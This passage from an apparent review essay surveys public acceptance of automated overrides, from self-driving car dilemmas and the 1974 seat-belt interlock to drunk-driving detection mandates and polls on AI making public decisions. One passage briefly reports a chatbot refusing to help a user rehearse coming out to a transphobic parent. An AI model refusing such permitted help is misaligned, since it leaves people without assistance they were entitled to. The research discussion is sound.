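| Protects its passenger | Protect their passengers | 10 in 10,000 |
| Sacrifices its passenger | Protect their passengers | 11 in 10,000 |
| Protects its passenger | Sacrifice their passengers | Close to 0 |
| Sacrifices its passenger | Sacrifice their passengers | 1 in 10,000 |

A resident who buys a car that protects its passengers lowers their own risk by 1 in 10,000, whatever their neighbors do. But if everyone buys one, everyone's risk is ten times higher than if all the cars sacrificed their passengers. Psychologists and economists call this a social dilemma, and the usual remedy is a law that applies to everyone.

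Participants disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. In the fifth study, 376 people read about either a human driver or an algorithm that could make it. They rated the sacrifice as equally moral in both cases and were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms than of humans, but average support for a legal requirement stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every version. In the sixth study, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it.

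The fifth study is one of the few to compare humans and machines when an override protects other people, and it found no special objection to the machine. Bigman and Gray's participants did object to a machine driver, but they were judging who should make life-and-death decisions, not what the law should require. People may also be reluctant to make a law that orders a driver to kill himself, which would explain why they were more lenient toward human drivers.

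Bonnefon and colleagues worry that a law requiring self-driving cars to sacrifice their passengers to save more people could lead to more deaths, because it could put buyers off a technology that might prevent up to 90 percent of accidents. Suppose each person's chance of dying on the road were 100 in 10,000 with ordinary cars, 10 with self-driving cars that protect their passengers, and 1 with cars that followed the law. If the law made one person in ten keep an ordinary car, the average would be about 11, slightly worse than with no law. Even this result overstates the law's benefit, because it assumes that these dilemmas would cause all the remaining deaths.

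### How far to trust the surveys

The gap between 59 and 21 may be exaggerated, because each participant in the sixth study considered buying a car both with and without the law, and differences stand out more when people judge options side by side. Nobody could buy a fully self-driving car in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes at the start of a public debate might not last.

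Later critics raised other doubts. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred to buy the car that would sacrifice its passengers, and that most real cars carry only one person. Much of the reluctance to buy may come from imagining a relative in the car. But that can't explain the resistance to a law, because support for regulation stayed below the midpoint even among people who imagined riding alone. According to *Autonomous Vehicles an overview on system, cyber security, risks, issues* (2023), participants had too little information about what a casualty-minimizing rule would mean, and should have considered the situation from the perspectives of both passenger and pedestrian.

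In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of later research, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) explain that people's answers can change depending on whether they respond as passengers, as other road users or without knowing which they will be. In the imaginary town, someone who didn't know whether they would be in the car or in front of it would have good reason to prefer the sacrifice. The researchers also acknowledge that the stories unrealistically treat collisions as certain, when a real car would have to weigh probabilities.

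Some researchers have observed what people do instead of asking what they would want. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had participants drive in virtual reality, including in a situation where they could sacrifice themselves. Participants mostly spared the larger number of people. But no lives were at risk, and choosing to sacrifice oneself is different from buying a car that would make that choice for its owner.

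Most drivers may never experience such a crash, but it still seems to matter to buyers. In one study the review cites, they named it among the top issues in deciding whether to adopt a self-driving car.

### The car that would not start

The seat-belt interlock was a much milder override, but it affected people on every trip. Belts had been standard in new American cars since the late 1960s, yet only 12 to 15 percent of people wore them, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, wanted automatic protection, such as air bags, and required a buzzer and a flashing light in the meantime. Drivers turned these off by knotting the belt or fastening it and tucking it behind the seat.

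From August 15, 1973, NHTSA required an interlock that was harder to fool. The engine would not start unless sensors detected that someone had sat down and then pulled out or fastened the belt. This was a paternalistic override, since a belt mainly protects the person wearing it.

The interlock increased belt use at first. Researchers watching traffic in several cities found that 59 percent of drivers in 1974 models wore belts, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models with the buzzer and 23 percent in 1972 models with no reminder. A later NHTSA study in 19 cities found 67 percent belt use in interlock cars. The effect then faded as many drivers disconnected the device or found ways around it. Others complained to their representatives.

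NHTSA had some warning that drivers would resist the interlock. Before introducing it, the agency had paid for one study, in rental cars, and a third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. Drivers wore belts on 56 percent of trips with an interlock and about 50 percent with a buzzer, which was not a reliable difference. People rarely tamper with a car they have to return, so using rental cars hid both the buzzer's weakness and drivers' resistance to the interlock.

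Drivers had practical reasons to be annoyed. The belts were clumsy, the sensors were unreliable, and drivers couldn't let the engine idle without buckling up. Many people who didn't wear belts also thought belts were dangerous. Marist Poll adds that the device made many drivers feel controlled, a problem that better sensors would not have fixed.

In November 1974, Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* reported that the House of Representatives had "overwhelmingly" passed a bill to ban the interlock. The ban was already law by then, and since October 27 it had stopped NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The short reminder that replaced them had almost no effect on belt use. In a study of rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 percent of drivers with the reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers without one.

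### How belts became normal

Americans didn't much like the idea of belt laws either. In a 1978 survey, they preferred automatic protection by two to one over policies that forced people to buckle up, whether through an interlock or a fine. Yet belt laws spread quickly after 1984, when only about 14 percent of people wore belts. By 1992 the laws covered 93 percent of the population, and by about 2002 belt use had reached 75 percent.

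Seat belt laws spread mainly because of federal pressure and industry lobbying, not popular demand. In 1984 the Secretary of Transportation, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in air bags or automatic belts, but offered to drop the order if states covering two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by 1989. The car industry then lobbied hard for those laws. They didn't spread fast enough to cancel the order, but they stayed in force. Enforcement also affected belt use, which was 80 percent where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt and 69 percent elsewhere.

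These figures measure how people behaved and don't show whether they thought the law was legitimate. A 2022 survey of 2,274 American adults provides better evidence of a change in opinion. Ehsani, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Public Support for Vehicle Technology to Prevent Operation by Impaired Drivers*, found that 57.1 percent thought all new cars should have seat-belt interlocks, the device Congress had rejected.

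People may have come to value safety more, but an interlock would also affect far fewer of them now. In 1973 it overruled most drivers every time they started the car. As the Transportation Research Board points out, a habitual belt wearer rarely or never notices the device, however intrusive it is. Most people who supported an interlock in 2022 probably wore belts already, so it would have overruled other drivers rather than them.

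Some drivers would want an interlock. In the early 2000s, about a fifth of American drivers wore belts only some or most of the time, and many drivers said they would like to be wearing one in a crash but hadn't formed the habit. For them, an interlock would enforce their own ideals, as refusing the cigarettes would for the smoker who wants to quit. In interviews, nearly two-thirds of these part-time users found stronger reminders acceptable. But the Transportation Research Board concluded that drivers generally accept a system less the more intrusive it is, so even people who share the goal seem to mind how forcefully it is imposed.

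### Speeding, phones and drink

The 2022 survey covered six technologies, and the same people gave their opinion of each.

| Technology in all new cars | Type of intervention | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue warnings | Soft | 77.3% |
| Prevention of impaired driving | Hard | 64.9% |
| Seat-belt interlocks | Hard | 57.1% |
| Speed warnings | Soft | 53.1% |
| Cell phone blockers | Hard | 37.4% |
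| Speed limiters | Hard | 30.7% |

Speed limiters have 22 points less support than speeding warnings, though both have the same purpose. Force clearly matters, but it doesn't explain the whole ranking, because more people support a car that stops a drunk driver from driving than one that warns a speeding driver. The need to protect others doesn't explain it either, since speed limiters and phone blockers protect other road users but are less popular than belt interlocks.

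The order fits better with how often respondents expect to be overruled themselves. Most drivers presumably speed or use a phone far more often than they drive drunk. Comparing support with people's own driving habits would be the obvious way to check this, but Ehsani and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union have needed intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and either warns the driver or reduces power. The driver can override it with the accelerator or switch it off, although it comes back on the next time the car starts. This makes it a mild intervention, closer to the warning in Ehsani and colleagues' survey than to the limiter. The Hawaii Legislature's *S.B. No. 2646* (2026), a bill from January, would require a similar system that can be fully disabled, starting with the 2030 model year.

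The United States has gone further on drunk driving, at least on paper. In a 2021 law, Congress told NHTSA to require technology that detects impaired drivers without their having to do anything, and prevents or limits driving. In Ehsani and colleagues' survey, 63.4 percent supported the law. In a more recent survey by AAA, the motoring organization, 67 percent would require all new cars to have technology that prevents drunk driving. Mothers Against Drunk Driving's *77% of Americans back federal action requiring vehicle technology* gives a higher figure from an Ipsos poll, but the group campaigns for the technology.

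The final rule was due in November 2024. In February 2026, NHTSA told Congress in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* that no product on the market could detect drunk drivers both passively and accurately. It set no date for a rule, and by late October it had still not formally proposed one (Fix, *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, 2026).

False alarms are a large part of the problem. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warns that even 99.9 percent accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors, but an error on one trip in a thousand would come to about 227 million. At that rate, someone who drives three times a day would be stranded while sober about once a year. There were about 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, so if the system caught 99.9 percent of those and wrongly stopped 0.1 percent of sober trips, only about 36 percent of the drivers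 it stopped would be drunk. OpenAI faced the same difficulty in detecting distressed users.

### The "kill switch" dispute

Opponents of the 2021 law call the technology a "kill switch". Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, warned that the government would control people's cars (Associated Press, *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?*). MADD (2026) replies that the law doesn't authorize remote shutdown, tracking or the sharing of drivers' data. The alcohol industry's trade group also defends the law.

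Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky has an objection that would apply even if officials had no access to the car. He described a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbor's pet, and whose car then registers her as impaired and shuts down. The dashboard, he said, could be "your judge, your jury, and your executioner". He worries about a machine that nobody can argue with, as did many of the Finnish care-home residents who imagined a robot nurse.

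Congress has wavered on the mandate. According to The Washington Times (2023), 199 Republicans and two Democrats voted to block its funding in November 2023 and narrowly lost. Massie's attempt in January 2026 lost by a wider margin, 164 to 268. But in June the House Appropriations Committee backed an amendment that would deny money for the rule and allow the government only to study the technology.

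The delay is weak evidence of public hostility. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA also proposed giving carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its standard for automatic emergency braking, again on the grounds that the technology wasn't ready. Automatic braking seldom goes against drivers' wishes, because few drivers want to hit the car in front.

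### Why some overrides lasted

Breath-testing interlocks, which can also stop a car from starting, have survived for decades. Many states require them for drivers convicted of drunk driving. MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) credits them with blocking millions of trips, though it gives half the states failing grades for their laws.

| Measure | Mainly protects | Driver's way out | Imposed by | Result |
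|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | The person overruled | Tampering | Federal agency | Ended after 14 months |
| Seat-belt laws | The person overruled | Risking a fine | States | Lasted |
| Breath interlock for offenders | Others | None intended | States | Lasted |
| EU speed assistance | Both | Switching it off | European Union | In force |
| Impaired-driver detection | Others | None specified | Congress | No rule yet |

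People are probably more willing to accept an override that protects others, but seat belt laws have lasted even though they mainly protect the person wearing the belt. Protecting others also doesn't guarantee early acceptance, since the mandate for cars to detect drunk drivers is still in dispute even though drunk drivers kill thousands of other people.

Being able to refuse a measure seems to matter more when it applies to everyone. Drivers can ignore a belt law and risk a fine, or switch off European speed assistance, but they could get past the 1974 seat-belt interlock only by tampering with the car. Drivers can't ignore or switch off the breath interlock either, and it has lasted. But it applies to convicted offenders, and the public may think they have lost the right to object.

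The number of people overruled can't be the whole explanation. When belt laws arrived, about 86 percent of people didn't wear belts, so the laws formally overruled nearly as many drivers as the interlock had. But police stopped only a few of them, whereas the interlock stopped every unbelted driver on every trip. People may find it easier to tolerate a rule they can sometimes break than a machine that enforces it every time.

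Time may also have helped. *A review of public opinion towards alcohol controls in Australia* reports that support for random breath testing in New South Wales rose from 64 percent before police introduced it in 1982 to 85 percent a year later. It concludes that governments needn't fear a backlash, because support tends to grow once people have lived with a measure. But a year of living with the interlock turned people against it. Sober drivers lose a few minutes to an occasional breath test and might see some benefit, while the interlock overruled unbelted drivers every day in 1974.

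It is unclear whether people accept an override more readily from representatives they can vote out. The belt laws suggest that they do, since state legislatures passed them, while unelected officials required the interlock. But the belt laws also came a decade later, when belts were better and the industry was campaigning for the laws. Congress itself ordered impaired-driver detection, and people still disagree about it.

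The evidence also doesn't show whether people object mainly to false alarms or to being controlled, because the 1974 interlock provoked both complaints and critics of the new mandate raise both. A sensor that hardly ever stopped a sober driver would help to tell them apart, since opposition should fall sharply if accuracy was the main problem, but not if people objected to a car that could refuse them at all.

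## Would people accept a machine's moral judgment in decisions that bind everyone?

In polls, most people want humans to stay in charge of AI. In experiments, people view a public decision less favorably when an algorithm makes it alone, but they object much less when politicians decide with an algorithm's help.

Public decisions differ from an assistant's refusals because nobody can opt out of them. The smoker can delete her assistant, but she can't pick another national budget or bail system. People who lose a vote generally put up with the result, partly because they had a vote and will get another. If a machine decided such matters, something would have to replace that vote.

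### What the polls ask

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that they called this "extremely" or "very" important. The question didn't specify which humans should have control, or whether control means approving each decision or only being able to switch a system off.

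It matters which humans oversee AI, because Americans distrust most of those who might do it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 74 percent of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and only 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of it. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Neither option covered an AI that does people good against their wishes. Eighty-six percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, but the question didn't specify who would write the standards.

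Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that 85 percent of 1,344 American adults surveyed in November wanted AI to be subservient to humans. This doesn't clearly show that they would reject any machine that overrides people, because it can be unclear what subservience requires. If a smoker told her assistant three weeks ago not to order cigarettes, it follows that instruction by refusing her order tonight. A machine also can't be subservient to two people when they want different things.

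So a person who gave the majority answer to all these questions could believe that no machine should ever make a public decision, or could support an AI that acted on people's considered wishes, provided that humans had authorized it and could stop it.

The polls mostly measure fear of harm. Quinnipiac's poll came after public warnings about rogue AI agents, and 73 percent of its respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Recent news may have raised these figures, but the unease isn't new. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent held that view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 percent in September.

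In 2019, Rubio and Lastra found that 25 percent of Europeans surveyed were somewhat or totally in favor of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In a German survey, only about 15 percent favored using AI in political decisions at all. A quarter is surprisingly high for such a drastic proposal, though some of those respondents may have been expressing dissatisfaction with politicians.

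### A say, a fair procedure and good results

People who distrust politicians might accept a machine's judgment as the better of two bad options. Researchers in Germany have tested a similar idea. They divide perceived legitimacy into three parts: whether citizens have a say (input legitimacy), whether the procedure is fair and open (throughput legitimacy) and whether the results are good (output legitimacy).

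In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read about how the European Union divides its annual budget. Some read that politicians decide, as they do now, some that an algorithm would decide alone, and some that an algorithm would suggest a budget for the politicians to pass. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending. The table shows how far ratings of each arrangement using an algorithm differed from ratings of politicians alone, on five-point scales.

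| What participants rated | Algorithm alone | Politicians with an algorithm's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens having a say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fair procedure | −0.35 | No reliable difference |
| Reaching the EU's goals | −0.22 | No reliable difference |
| Accepting the decision | −0.35 | No reliable difference |

Participants had a poor opinion of the existing system, rating politicians only 1.90 out of 5 for giving citizens a say, but they rated the algorithm even lower. They also rated the algorithm's results lower, although the budget was identical, so their views of the decider seem to have affected their views of the outcome. People could mark down a machine's decisions in the same way even if its judgment were excellent.

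The text said the algorithm would use all available data to deliver optimal results, but didn't define "optimal." What counts as optimal is the moral question in a budget, because someone has to decide how much farmers matter compared with scientists. Participants might have rated the algorithm higher if they had known and shared its priorities. They were also unpaid volunteers, mostly university-educated, and may have thought more than most people about the EU's democratic shortcomings.

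Two of the same researchers repeated the comparison in a more concrete case. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 German citizens about politicians choosing sites for wind turbines, either alone or with support from an AI. The results were similar. Participants felt that citizens had slightly less of a say when an AI was involved, but there was no detectable difference in their ratings of the procedure or its outcome. Describing the energy supply as a security threat, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, didn't make the AI more acceptable relative to politicians alone.

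Leaving the final decision to politicians therefore seems to remove most of the objection, but not the feeling of having less say. Having the AI find out what people want may not fix this. Some researchers already use software to infer local opinion from social media posts, but Lünich and colleagues review earlier studies in which such indirect participation didn't make people feel they had more say. People apparently see a difference between being asked what they want and having a machine infer it.

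Most participants in the wind study presumably had no reason to expect a turbine near their own home. About half of Germans accept onshore wind farms in general, but only 35 percent accept one within 500 meters of where they live. People who lose out from a decision may judge the decider more harshly. This fits research on courts, where people who disapprove of a ruling tend to see the court as less legitimate.

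### Better service, less control

A government could use AI well and still leave its citizens feeling powerless. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read three short descriptions, about checking tax returns, approving welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. At random, a description covered either human officials or an AI that handled routine work and brought clear benefits. Some of the AI descriptions added one of three warnings:

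- The state would come to depend on the AI and lose the staff who could replace it.
- People might be unable to challenge its decisions properly.
- Nobody could easily see how it reached them.

When participants read only about the benefits, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. But the feeling of losing control also rose, from an average of 4.14 with human officials to 4.50 on a seven-point scale. With any of the warnings, that feeling reached about 5.4 and trust fell below its level with human officials. More than a quarter of the total increase in the feeling of losing control therefore occurred even when participants read no warning.

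The rise in trust comes partly from the wording. One of the two trust statements was about the government making "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that AI would make things more efficient. The control statements were broader, and one attributed decisions affecting the participant's life to "anonymous forces beyond my control". The two results don't conflict, because people can believe that their government has become both faster and more remote.

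The effect of the warnings is harder to interpret because participants got no similar warning about human officials, who can also be opaque and hard to challenge. A fairer test would warn some participants about unaccountable officials and see whether trust fell as far. The experiment shows that warnings about AI have a strong effect, but it does not show that people prefer a human bureaucracy once they have considered its faults.

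Wuttke and colleagues expect what they call "failure by success". A government introduces AI for routine work, people like the faster service, and the government expands its use. Citizens then notice that they can't contest the AI's decisions or go back to the old system, and their support collapses. The warnings are meant to simulate that later stage, although reading a paragraph may not resemble years of dealing with a machine.

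Some governments have already faced a backlash over algorithms. In the Netherlands, an algorithm that looked for fraud in child benefits wrongly accused thousands of families, and the government resigned in 2021. Britain's education department dropped an algorithm that replaced students' exam grades during the pandemic. The anger shows that people hold the government responsible for the machine it chose. But many people considered both systems' results unjust, so their anger doesn't show that they would reject a machine that judged well.

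### Does familiarity breed acceptance?

Technologists often argue that people resist a useful invention until they get used to it. A 2023 field experiment tested whether experience with a machine in charge makes people more accepting of it. The researchers hired American workers through Mechanical Turk and offered two tasks, one paying $3 and supposedly suited to people who see the bigger picture, the other paying $1. Either an algorithm or a named member of staff then told the workers which task they would get. In fact the tasks were assigned at random, and everyone did the same work under different labels.

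Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked the workers whether they would support using algorithms instead of people for parole, visas, food stamps, police patrols and other public decisions. Among the 1,502 who answered, support did not detectably depend on whether they had had an algorithm as a boss or whether the algorithm had given them the task they wanted.

The workers noticed whether a human or an algorithm was in charge. Those under the algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the work. One complained that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". But a worker under the human manager made much the same complaint, writing that "Danielle has no idea who I am". Some of the resentment was about having their abilities judged by a stranger, whether human or algorithm.

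Information changed more minds than experience did. Workers were assigned to read eight expert comments. Some read comments that were mostly favorable to AI, some read mostly unfavorable ones, and others read about fashion. Workers who read favorable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to increase enforcement against illegal building. Unfavorable comments reduced support by 8 points. Even workers who were initially skeptical became more supportive of AI after reading about its advantages.

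Neither kind of comment changed opinions much about parole or restraining orders, where support for AI was already lowest. These decisions punish or restrict individuals, so they come closest to a machine passing moral judgment. An information campaign might therefore increase support for an algorithm that sends out building inspectors but have little effect on support for one that decides who stays in prison.

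One short job is a weak dose of familiarity, and only 15 percent of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, which had just come out. Since then, using AI has become ordinary, but opinion hasn't warmed. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. Sentience Institute has surveyed a new sample of Americans in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and found them significantly more worried about AI at the end than at the beginning. (It gives no earlier figure for the 85 percent who want AI to be subservient, so that share may not have changed.)

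These trends can't show that using AI makes people dislike it, because warnings about jobs and rogue agents spread over the same years. Without daily use, opinion might have become even more negative. Using a chatbot also does little to prepare people for living under a machine's authority. Drivers in New South Wales came to support random breath tests after living with them, but no public has yet lived under laws made by a machine.

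The survey series also bears on Bigman and Gray's explanation that people object to machines because machines lack full minds. More Americans saw AI as having emotions in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the level had returned to that of 2021. About 17 percent think some current AIs are sentient, almost the same as the 18 percent in 2021. If people want a moral judge that can feel, the growing fluency of chatbots over those five years has not convinced more of them that AI can. Building a sentient AI would also meet resistance, because 69 percent support banning it.

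### What people ask for when someone consults them

Companies could try to earn acceptance by asking the public which values an AI should follow. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed 1,500 open-ended answers from PRISM, an existing dataset, in which respondents described in a few sentences how an AI should always behave.

| Trait | Share who asked for it | Share who rejected it |
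|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | 0% |
| Friendliness and care | 23% | Under 1% |
| Human likeness | 9% | 5% |
| Safety guardrails | 7% | 3% |
| Obedience | 5% | Under 1% |
| Influencing users or taking sides | 1% | 18% |

Truthfulness was the only trait that more than a quarter of people requested, and those people disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted claims backed by sources or expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted unpopular views they believed others were suppressing. A machine that settled a moral dispute by appealing to the truth would satisfy only some of the people who had asked for truthfulness.

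Respondents rejected influence over users' opinions more than any other trait. Many of those who rejected it wanted to make their own decisions, and one asked the AI to "leave the decision to the human". Others worried about bias, whether Western, left-wing or right-wing. Both groups would probably object for the same reasons to an AI that told people what they would think if they were wiser.

Most respondents who mentioned guardrails wanted them, but about a quarter were opposed. Many with mixed feelings suggested a softer intervention, in which the AI would warn users and then let them continue. One respondent was frustrated that a chatbot had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

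These percentages show what came to mind first, not everything people care about. Answers averaged 40 words, and someone who didn't mention obedience may have taken it for granted. Nobody mentioned democracy, but the question was about a chatbot's behavior, not government. Sorting the answers by trait also required judgment, and two people who sorted the same sample agreed only moderately.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, whose views the company compared with the rules it had already written in its Model Spec. Participants largely agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some where they didn't. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80 percent agreement. The survey's example requests concerned principles on which people could reasonably differ, such as fairness. In a follow-up, OpenAI explains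 that participants rated possible criteria for the answers, indicating whether the model should meet or avoid each one and how much they cared, from 0 to 10. They could also write their own criteria, but nobody else rated those.

OpenAI presents this kind of consultation as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. It gives people some say, but OpenAI wrote the rules and the examples, and chose which disagreements to act on. Participants were also judging how a chatbot should answer. They could agree with nearly every rule and still think that a company has no right to set rules for everyone.

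A consultation's effect on perceived legitimacy would also depend on people who never took part. Researchers could show three groups the same set of rules, telling one group that a company wrote them, another that a company wrote them after surveying 1,000 people, and the third that an elected assembly wrote them, then ask each group whether an AI was entitled to enforce them. Using AI to run the consultation might not help. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) refers to an "AI penalty" in its title, and Wuttke and colleagues cite it as evidence that people react badly to AI in public participation.

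### Beyond rich Western countries

Nearly all the polls and experiments on government described above took place in the United States, Britain or Germany. People elsewhere might be more willing to accept a machine's authority, but there is little evidence on this.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between medical, financial and educational AI systems that followed different ethical principles. Privacy, fairness and transparency mattered most overall, ahead of "freedom and autonomy", though priorities varied with the country and the kind of system. People may value autonomy less when they have to trade it against other principles than when a pollster asks about human control on its own.

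The largest group, 47 percent of participants, cared about only one of the principles, responsibility, meaning that someone is accountable for the system. Carroll and colleagues call them "ethically disengaged" and think they leave ethics to regulators, though some may have found the choices tedious. If Carroll and colleagues are right, nearly half of users would accept a machine's values as long as they trusted whoever supervised it. Gillespie and colleagues' international survey partly supports this, since confidence in institutional safeguards explained trust in AI better than age, gender or education did.

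Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that people in Asian countries are more likely than others to see AI as good for society, and that Kapania and colleagues found Indian users crediting AI with an authority that exceeded its abilities. People can trust a machine to be right without thinking it is entitled to decide, though that trust might make them more likely to think so. In discussions in Nigeria, Germany and Japan, participants in all three countries wanted AI in education to be accessible, but Nigerians meant that its answers should be of good quality, while Germans and Japanese meant that it should adapt to each student. A worldwide poll could therefore record agreement on a word that people understand differently.

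Even the more international samples leave out most of the world. PRISM's respondents had ties to 75 countries, but all were English-speaking online workers, and its African participants came from a single country. LLMBase describes OpenAI's participants by their countries of origin, which may not be where they live now. Someone who grew up in Lagos and answers surveys in London can't represent people whom the Nigerian state would subject to a machine's decisions.
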